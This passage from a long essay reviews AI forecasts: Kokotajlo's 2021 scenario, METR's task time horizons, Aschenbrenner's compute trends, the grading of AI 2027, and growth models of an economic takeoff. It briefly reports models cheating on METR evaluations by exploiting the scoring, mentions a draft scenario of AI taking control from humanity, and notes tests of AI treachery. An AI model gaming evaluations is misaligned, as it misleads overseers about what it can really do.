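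Kokotajlo wrote of 2026, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Early that year, both he and Collier judged this correct. His wrong account of 2025 therefore did little harm to his account of 2026, even though he had based the later account on the earlier one. He seems to have had reasons to expect assistants that did not depend on how he imagined developers would build them.

Some of the smaller details are close too. In the story's 2025, safety researchers set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, but the results are confusing enough that people can find evidence in them for almost any view. Collier said this had happened a lot in 2025. In the story, an AI also writes most of a LessWrong post that scores more than 100 points, but neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could remember that happening.

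He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He told Collier that the number was already in the billions, and that if anything he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He also predicted that the new products would not have accelerated world GDP growth, just as the internet had not. That has held so far, and it was a harder prediction than it looks, because in the same passage he also expected the stock market to go crazy over AI and money to pour into chip factories.

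The scenario ends with what Kokotajlo called chatbot class consciousness, a story that chatbots and their users gradually build about what chatbots are and want. Users keep asking chatbots about their feelings. Companies at first suppress the answers, then relent because bland chatbots are boring. The chatbots end up complaining of pain and injustice and hoping for a shared utopia. Kokotajlo considers this partly right. The early stock reply that a language model has no feelings did not last, and Anthropic has since written a constitution that sets out a character for its models. But he thinks he overestimated market pressure. Collier pointed out that the developers of Claude and Grok seem to have chosen their models' personalities out of conviction.

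### The propaganda that did not appear

The scenario's section on 2024 gives more space to AI propaganda than to any other subject, and this is Kokotajlo's clearest error. In the story, Russia and others fill social media with cheap machine-written posts, political campaigns train models on how readers' opinions shift, and censorship spreads. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a conservative "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment system.

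None of this happened on anything like that scale. Elon Musk bought Twitter and turned it into X, but many left-wing users stayed. In 2025 Kokotajlo joked that things might be "basically on track", but a year later he told Collier that he had basically missed.

He told Collier that his usual explanation is that governments, companies and parties were slower to use the technology than he had feared, though he was no longer sure of this. His other explanation was that he had extended a political trend that later reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and willing to influence debate through moderation, so he expected them to use AI the same way and conservatives to leave. That kind of moderation then fell out of fashion, and some companies came to support Donald Trump. Company politics has been less predictable from past trends than computation has. The same part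 of the scenario mentions "Harris' election" in passing, implying that Kamala Harris would win the presidency in 2024, but Trump won.

Kokotajlo still thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. A reader of the interview went further, arguing that the prediction was right in a less visible form, since chatbots flatter their users and recommendation systems shape what people see. That may be true, but a claim that can be right without anyone noticing has little value as a forecast.

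### The 2025 grading

The only outside grading of the scenario appears to be *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, from February 2025. The grader went through the sections on 2022 to 2024, picked out everything that could pass for a meaningful prediction and scored each on two scales taken from an earlier report on futurists. The correctness scale runs from 0 for clearly wrong, through 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, to 2 for clearly right. The difficulty scale has five steps:

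1. already generally known
2. the consensus of experts
3. speculative but on trend
4. above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The first three rows of counts are the grader's, and the averages and bottom row are calculated from them. The grader's totals are slightly off, with 8 partly right and 6 wrong out of 35, while the text elsewhere counts 33 predictions. The grader also reports an average correctness of 1.43, but the yearly rows give 1.34. These discrepancies don't change the overall result that a little over half the claims were right and that the share fell for later years.

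The other headline figure is an average "smartness" of 3.37 out of 10, where smartness is correctness multiplied by difficulty. Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives 2.4, the average difficulty of the claims weighted by correctness. So the claims Kokotajlo got right were, on average, between expert consensus and speculation along an existing trend. Every claim that scored 0 had a difficulty of at least 3. Hindsight may have lowered the difficulty scores, because a prediction that came true tends to look easier afterwards.

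The grader spent about an hour on this, relying mostly on intuition and occasionally searching the web. Eli Lifland, who had entered Steinhardt's contest and is a member of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, commented on the scores, and the grader changed several of them. Lifland did not check every prediction and does not endorse every score.

Many of the items are vague, such as "The hype is building", for 2022. The grader marked the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 as wrong, but a reader replied that the claim seemed "completely on the money". The grader also tried to automate the work with OpenAI's o3-mini, whose correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a maximum of 2. This is weak evidence of how much a second person would have disagreed, because o3-mini could not search the web and its training data ended in October 2023.

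Outside comparisons are rough. The novelist Isaac Asimov scored 0.82 for correctness on the same scales, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The annual State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own predictions for the following year, is a closer match. Of 59 predictions made between 2018 and 2024, it counts 31 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. If partly right counts as half, the report scores 59% and Kokotajlo 67%. If only clear successes count, they are nearly level, with 53% for the report and 54% for Kokotajlo. His claims looked up to about three years ahead and the report's only one, but the report's predictions are meant to be unlikely, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, while much of what he wrote was general.

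Nobody seems to have graded the claims for 2025 and 2026 independently. The fullest review is Collier's interview with Kokotajlo, who assesses his own predictions. Collier calls them "frighteningly accurate" in the introduction.

### What the scenario took from the compute models

The scenario's numbers come largely from Cotra's biological anchors report. Her inputs imply that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kokotajlo predicted 5 × 10²⁵. The grader listed his compute figure among the three most impressive predictions, and part of the credit for it belongs to her report.

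Kokotajlo's two adjustments both improved on her figures. He thought that compute would get cheaper and methods would improve about 50% faster than she expected, and that developers would be willing to spend slightly less than she expected.

| Change from 2020 to 2025 | Cheaper compute | Better methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 4× | 4× | 16× |
| Kokotajlo | 10× | 10× | 100× |
| Later estimates | about 10× | 41× to 243× | 410× to 2,430× |

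The estimates in the bottom row base the price of compute on Grok 4's cost. For algorithmic progress, they use the rates from Gundlach and colleagues and a threefold gain each year. Kokotajlo was close on the price of compute. He made the same mistake as Cotra about algorithms, but to a lesser degree, and he was right to expect less spending than she did.

Kokotajlo and Cotra projected nearly the same growth in compute but reached very different dates. When Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, his median for artificial general intelligence was around 2029, while Cotra's for transformative AI was 2050. The milestones differ, but most of the gap must come from how much computation each thought necessary. If Kokotajlo's two tenfold gains continued at the same rate until 2029 and a developer then spent $3 billion on a run, that run would be equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is more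 than the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and a tenth of the median of her short-horizon anchor. The $3 billion is illustrative, since the published scenario stops in 2026.

In 2022, Cotra counted the lack of AI assistants as a reason for later dates, but her model does not include customers or products, so she could not have used it to check whether that lack mattered. In Kokotajlo's story, people in 2022 talk about an assistant that buys a USB stick, but nobody has a good one. A forecaster who believed the story would not have seen the lack of assistants as a reason to change their dates.

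A model like Cotra's is better than a scenario at keeping a forecast consistent. Kokotajlo put the largest models at half a trillion parameters in 2023 and wrote that nothing substantially bigger appeared in 2024, but he described the models of 2025 as already having trillions of parameters. A formula linking each year to the next would have exposed the conflict.

The story also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The grader could count how many claims came true but couldn't tell whether Kokotajlo had been 60% or 95% sure of them. His wrong prediction about the spread of propaganda was a bad failure if he was nearly certain of it, but no great failure if it was only his best guess and he gave it a one-in-five chance.

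Kokotajlo regards scenarios as a supplement to numerical forecasting. He told Collier that writing out a possibility in full sometimes makes it seem more plausible and sometimes exposes plot holes that can't be fixed. He said he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves when he reached that point in the story. He also thinks that people who argue in terms such as "fast" and "slow" takeoff often misunderstand each other, and that comparing two stories would clear up some of the confusion.

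### Method, author or luck

Many of the correct predictions came from reasoning about the technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at what existed and asked what the obvious next step was. If a model predicts text well, developers will train it to produce text well, which gives a chatbot. They will then let it write at length before answering, and later have several copies check and direct one another. He added that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

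The step-by-step method alone does not explain the scenario's success, because it also produced the propaganda story. Each year of that story followed plausibly from the last, but by 2026 the account was far from reality. The grader had the sense that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. This fits the idea that the author's knowledge mattered more than his method, since he knew a good deal about language models.

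A reader, Thane (2025), asked Kokotajlo whether his advantage came from unusually good predictions or from paying attention to the right things when few others did. Kokotajlo replied that the best way to make unusually good predictions was to notice what matters early and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. He also recalled people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the scenario seemed "about right". If so, he was writing down what a small, well-informed group already expected in 2021. By 2025 Thane found AI 2027 ordinary in comparison, and Kokotajlo guessed that this was mostly because Thane had learned more about AI in the meantime. A forecaster with the same habits should expect a smaller advantage now that many more people watch the field.

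It is harder to tell how much of the scenario's reputation comes from selection. Few people would have gone back to grade a 2021 scenario that had turned out badly. Astral Codex Ten's verdict, "He got it all right", is the sort of line that makes a forecast famous, although the post immediately qualifies it with a list of errors. But the scenario had admirers early on: Kokotajlo recalls insiders praising it when it was new, and OpenAI hired him in 2022, before most of the predictions had come due. The successes among its 35 claims are also less independent than they seem. If large models keep improving and the public takes to them, chatbots, hype, investment and revenue all follow, so one correct assumption accounts for many of the correct predictions.

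A proper test of the method needs other scenarios written the same way, chosen by graders before they know how the scenarios turned out. Kokotajlo hoped to collect more from colleagues and offered to run another workshop. No graded scenario of similar detail from 2021 or 2022 seems to exist, so his success can't be compared with any known failure. In a later attempt, *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, a robotics engineer wrote down specific guesses after a few days' thought. The engineer found the exercise useful for planning but did not expect the guesses to be very accurate.

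Later forecasts offer a partial comparison. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 it covered, all made between 2023 and 2025, overestimated progress. Its author warned that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Kokotajlo expected AI sooner than most, so his accuracy might be put down to optimism. However, the grader thought his account of 2022 to 2024 had, if anything, underestimated what models could do, which means optimism alone does not explain his results.

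The scenario's reputation also rests on its stopping at 2026. Kokotajlo had an unfinished draft for 2027, in which AI takes control from humanity, with runaway technological change following by about 2029. He found the takeover difficult to write and published the earlier years first. In a later note he said that many readers who expected advanced AI to be 20 or more years away had found the published part reasonable without realising where it led. People have so far been able to check only the years for which, as he told Thane, he was predicting fairly ordinary growth in AI capabilities.

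## Task-length and compute trend extrapolations of 2024 and 2025

By 2024 forecasters had several years of data on compute, efficiency and test scores, much of which Kokotajlo lacked when he wrote his scenario in 2021. The best-known forecasts of 2024 and 2025 extended the trends in these data a few years ahead. The most quoted trend, from METR, is the growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

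### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon reach the top score on any single test, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a skilled person. The researchers gathered 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take 1 to 30 seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, and the researchers used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

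Each model then attempted every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

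Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its chance of success is 80% on a task that takes a person 12 minutes, 20% on one that takes five hours, and 99% on one that takes about 17 seconds. The 17-second figure is only an illustration, because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure very high success rates. They did find that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

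Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon together and leave the growth rate about the same. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

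### The trend after one year

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.67 times in that period, which gives a forecast of 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, almost four times the forecast.

| Doubling time | Models used for the estimate | Forecast for February 2026 |
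|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 5.4 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023, revised tasks | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024, revised tasks | 15 hours |

The 89-day rate comes closest, but METR calculated it in January 2026, partly from models released during the year in question, so it was not available as a forecast. Kwa and colleagues had reported the 143-day rate alongside their main result and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. A forecaster who gave more weight to recent models would have done better, but would still have forecast less than half the measured value.

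*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The low end is above 3.2 hours, so noise in that measurement alone does not explain the miss. But the interval is wide enough to fit every other row of the table. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

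The smaller rise in the model's 80% horizon is another reason for caution. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which draws on METR's data file, lists 50% horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. The 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. Much of the jump in the 50% horizon therefore came from the longest tasks, where METR had the least data.

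Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

In May 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the original study provided evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. These newer results weaken that argument. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it reaches one working month in mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original range. Even at the old 207-day rate, the higher starting point gives April 2028, which is still earlier than the original range.

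### Problems with the measurement

In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR (2026) reported that the revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, so the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In March METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 89-day rate predates that correction.

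A more serious problem is that METR's suite has too few tasks that the models still fail. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. If a model completes nearly every task, the curve has no upper end to fit, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Extrapolations such as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) therefore leave out models above that limit, which avoids bad data but also removes the models that would show whether growth was speeding up.

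Cheating, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. Neither choice is clearly right, since a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

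METR published its next revision in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the revision added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

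### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. By the end of 2027 he expected effective compute to be three to six orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, with a best guess of five, about the same as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from what he called unhobbling, which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting a chatbot reason at length or operate a computer.

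The table shows how his forecasts for the two numerical drivers fared over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The figures are in orders of magnitude and use the estimates from earlier sections.

| Driver | Aschenbrenner's trend | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.75 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.75 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Both together | 3.5 | 2.5 to 5.2 |

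Both inputs are on pace as far as anyone can tell. The range for compute is wide because Astra's total is undisclosed. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, is directly estimated to have used 1.2 to 1.7 orders of magnitude more compute, while the trend implied 1.2. Astral Codex Ten's figure for annual growth in effective compute is also close to his estimate of tenfold.

His forecast for data centres has held up too. He expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have the computing power of about a million H100 chips and to cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 70% of that computing power, and its cost is within his range. He overestimated AI revenue for mid-2026, though by less than a factor of two. He also expected open models to fall further behind the frontier, but the best Chinese ones stayed within several months of it.

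Aschenbrenner extended rates that researchers had already measured, so his input forecasts were easier to make than Cotra's in 2020. Predicting what a model will be able to do after a given increase in those inputs is harder. He thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His main reason was that the last increase of that size had led from a model that could barely write a coherent paragraph to GPT-4, but a single earlier increase is weak evidence for the effect of the next one.

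Unhobbling is the weakest part of the count because it has no agreed unit. The highest efficiency estimate in the table, sixfold a year, already includes post-training, so adding unhobbling to it counts some progress twice.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Like Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, it is a story, but it includes many numerical predictions. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its programming early in 2027 and by the end of that year has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all intellectual work.

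The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the AI 2027 scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario OpenAI's value takes about two months from publication to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion. The rise actually took about six months, a pace of roughly a third. The overall pace was about 0.65.

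The worst result was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The result for time horizon depends on which forecast is used for comparison. At 80% success, the time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published graph, which contained an error. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

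The group put overall progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace by averaging over categories of prediction. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The group preferred the lower figure because it considered compute less informative about the speed of AI progress. The category average is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the forecast date. The scenario's 2027 runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, which puts the rise to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, it would begin around May 2027.

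The forecasters graded their own predictions, so they had an interest in the result, and they also chose the categories and estimated some of the outcomes. But they published the graph error and concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, both of which lowered their grade. By summer 2026 they put the pace at 70–90%. Part of that change may be because the new grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench.

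Some of the predictions for the end of 2026 will be hard to meet. On the model's central path, the 80% time horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Mythos Preview's was about four hours in spring 2026. Reaching 120 hours by December would take nearly five doublings, one every eight weeks, which is much faster than any measured rate.

The scenario's prediction that AI would make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 looks better. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that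 events were several months ahead of the scenario.

The two figures match only by coincidence, because the scenario's measures AI's effect on software research alone, while METR's measures the growth of overall ability from every cause. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of the period. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

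The group's dates have moved in both directions. According to the Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), its new model in December 2025 put the automation of programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than the old model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, had already announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives a range of 2029 to 2032 after the February grading. After METR's November report, the group moved its dates earlier again. Mowshowitz's response, *Quickly, There's No Time*, implies that the group now thinks AI that can automate all AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027. The measured pace changed much less over that year than the dates did, so most of the movement came from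 revisions to the model and the group's reading of new evidence.

### Reliability

Critics of the time horizon often object to the 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability, which he sees as the main weakness of these models. He added that METR's suite would still have plenty of room to measure improvement if it required 80% or 95% success.

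One reply is that reliability arrives later but follows the same trend. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that, at the original growth rate, models would reach 80% success on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%. This assumes that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant. The ratio was about six for Opus 4.5 and ten for Opus 4.6, though uncertainty in the 50% horizon could account for the difference.

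A 50% success rate can also be useful when checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking the model's attempt takes half an hour. If the person tries the model first, they spend half an hour checking and have a 50% chance of still needing to do the eight hours of work, for an average of four and a half hours. This reasoning fails where mistakes are hard to detect or cannot be undone, and it gives little indication of when a company could leave the work entirely to AI.

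### Tests and real work

The tasks are also easier to define and score than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin called many of them extremely unrealistic and objected that METR's sample of people was small and biased. METR had acknowledged that its tasks require no cooperation with others, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Marcus had argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty for a machine.

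On that last point the data support METR, since the time a person needs for these tasks predicts models' success on them well. But that time depends on who the person is. When Kwa and colleagues tested work from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon on that scale is 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the others.

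Records from inside AI companies now provide a more direct test. The technology writer Ramez Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores implied task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He estimated that the original *AI 2027* path was more than 100 times too high for real work, though the forecasters had warned that a gap was likely.

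If real tasks improved at the same rate as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings to close, or under two years at 131 days each. Naam argues that real tasks improve more slowly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Figures for longer tasks are closer to the forecasts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, roughly matching or beating the original trend. But these are OpenAI's estimates of its own work, and researchers may delegate different tasks as the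 agents improve.

### The shape of the curve

A straight line on METR's graph means each doubling of task length takes the same time. Forecasters disagree about whether doublings will get faster, as AI helps with research, or slower, as money and chips run short. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

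A few measurements cannot show whether doubling times are constant, shrinking or growing. Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours and the next doubling takes 100 days. If every later doubling also takes 100 days, the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 18 months, and if each takes 10% more, in nearly three years. But the second doubling would end after 200 days in the first case, 190 in the second and 210 in the third. METR's intervals are far too wide for a ten-day difference to show.

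Task length is also an imperfect measure of progress, because the same proportional increase may not always require the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, shows that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in a given period may therefore partly reflect which tasks models were starting to complete at the time.

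For these reasons the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to the trend in coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In summer 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that it would be 20 when AI could replace a company's programmers, and that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. The uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach that level in spring 2028. The end point is easier to define than it is for a time horizon, but the starting point is less certain. An earlier METR experiment put the uplift at only about 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by almost a year.

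## Growth models and market signals of an economic takeoff

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy, and some researchers have tried to forecast that effect directly. They have used the history of world output, economic theory, how long people have been trying to build AI, and bond prices. Most of this work uses no data on AI models, so it is a partly independent check on the compute-based dates.

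### Twelve thousand years of growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In 1990 dollars, output rises from $1.6 billion, based on four million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, whereas under exponential growth it would stay constant. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

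Roodman's best-fitting curve reaches infinity in 2047. It gives an output of $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and those two points are enough to recover its approximate formula:

output = $500 trillion × (10 / (2047 − year))^1.79

The formula gives $1.5 billion for 10,000 BCE and $79 trillion for 2019, both close to the data. The annual growth rate it implies is about 1.79 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which works out to 0.2% in 1000 CE, 1.2% in 1900 and 6.4% in 2019.

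Roodman then added random shocks to the model and simulated thousands of possible histories. The median date for output to become infinite was still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never would was 1 in 10⁶⁹. These figures assume that the model has the right form and don't account for the chance that it doesn't.

He also checked how well the model would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, so the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

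Roodman took the model's infinite output as a sign that the model breaks down outside a certain range. When he added natural resources that growth could exhaust, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the economy is unstable over the long run and that AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion.

Similar curves have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and, evidently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that a 1993 population model by the economist Michael Kremer had fitted a million years of data until people stopped having more children as their incomes rose.

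Roodman's curve implies that the world economy will grow by about 8.5% in 2026, but actual growth has been roughly 3% a year since 2022. His own test showed that the curve was already wrong when he published it, and the gap between the curve and the data has widened since.

### When machines do the research

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explained why growth stopped accelerating and how AI could make it accelerate again. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Before about 1880, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, so rising output increased incomes instead of population. Growth in output per person at the economic frontier settled at about 2% a year.

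If AI systems could do people's work, companies could use output to build more of these systems, and the labour force would again grow with the economy.

An invented example shows the effect. Output equals technology multiplied by the number of production workers, and both start at 1. Each decade, researchers add 0.2 to technology for every unit of research labour, which also starts at 1. Ideas get harder to find, in the sense that the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain as technology advances. In the first case, people do all the work and their number stays constant. In the second, the economy spends a fifth of its output each decade on machines that do research. In the third, the same machines do both research and production.

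| Decade | People only: output (growth) | Machines do research: output (growth) | Machines do research and production: output (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 (20%) | 1.20 (20%) | 1.44 (44%) |
| 2 | 1.40 (17%) | 1.44 (20%) | 2.14 (49%) |
| 3 | 1.60 (14%) | 1.73 (20%) | 3.33 (55%) |
| 4 | 1.80 (13%) | 2.07 (20%) | 5.48 (64%) |
| 5 | 2.00 (11%) | 2.49 (20%) | 9.70 (77%) |

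In the model, growth slows if only people do research and production. If machines do the research, growth stops slowing, because the number of machine researchers rises as fast as ideas get harder to find. Growth would accelerate if ideas got harder to find more slowly. If machines also do the production, growth accelerates even without that change, because doubling both the machines and the technology quadruples output.

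Davidson found that many standard growth models produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which implies a chance of explosive growth from AI of more than 10%. In an appendix, he put his overall figure at about 30%. He also considered stagnation highly plausible without such AI, since a slowly growing population would supply few new researchers.

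The main objection concerns bottlenecks. If even one essential task cannot be automated, it can hold back the whole economy however cheap everything else becomes. Regulation, mining and slow physical experiments could do the same. Davidson replied that people would have enormous incentives to remove such obstacles, and that only one country would need to succeed. He thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. His conclusion depends more on that question than on the mathematics, because the growth models he reviewed give mostly similar results if full automation arrives.

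Most economists and superforecasters have given explosive growth much lower odds. In the survey of experts that Davidson cited, the average forecast for growth per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown the experts only 20th-century data and had not mentioned AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had discussed AI for months, yet gave a 3% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100.

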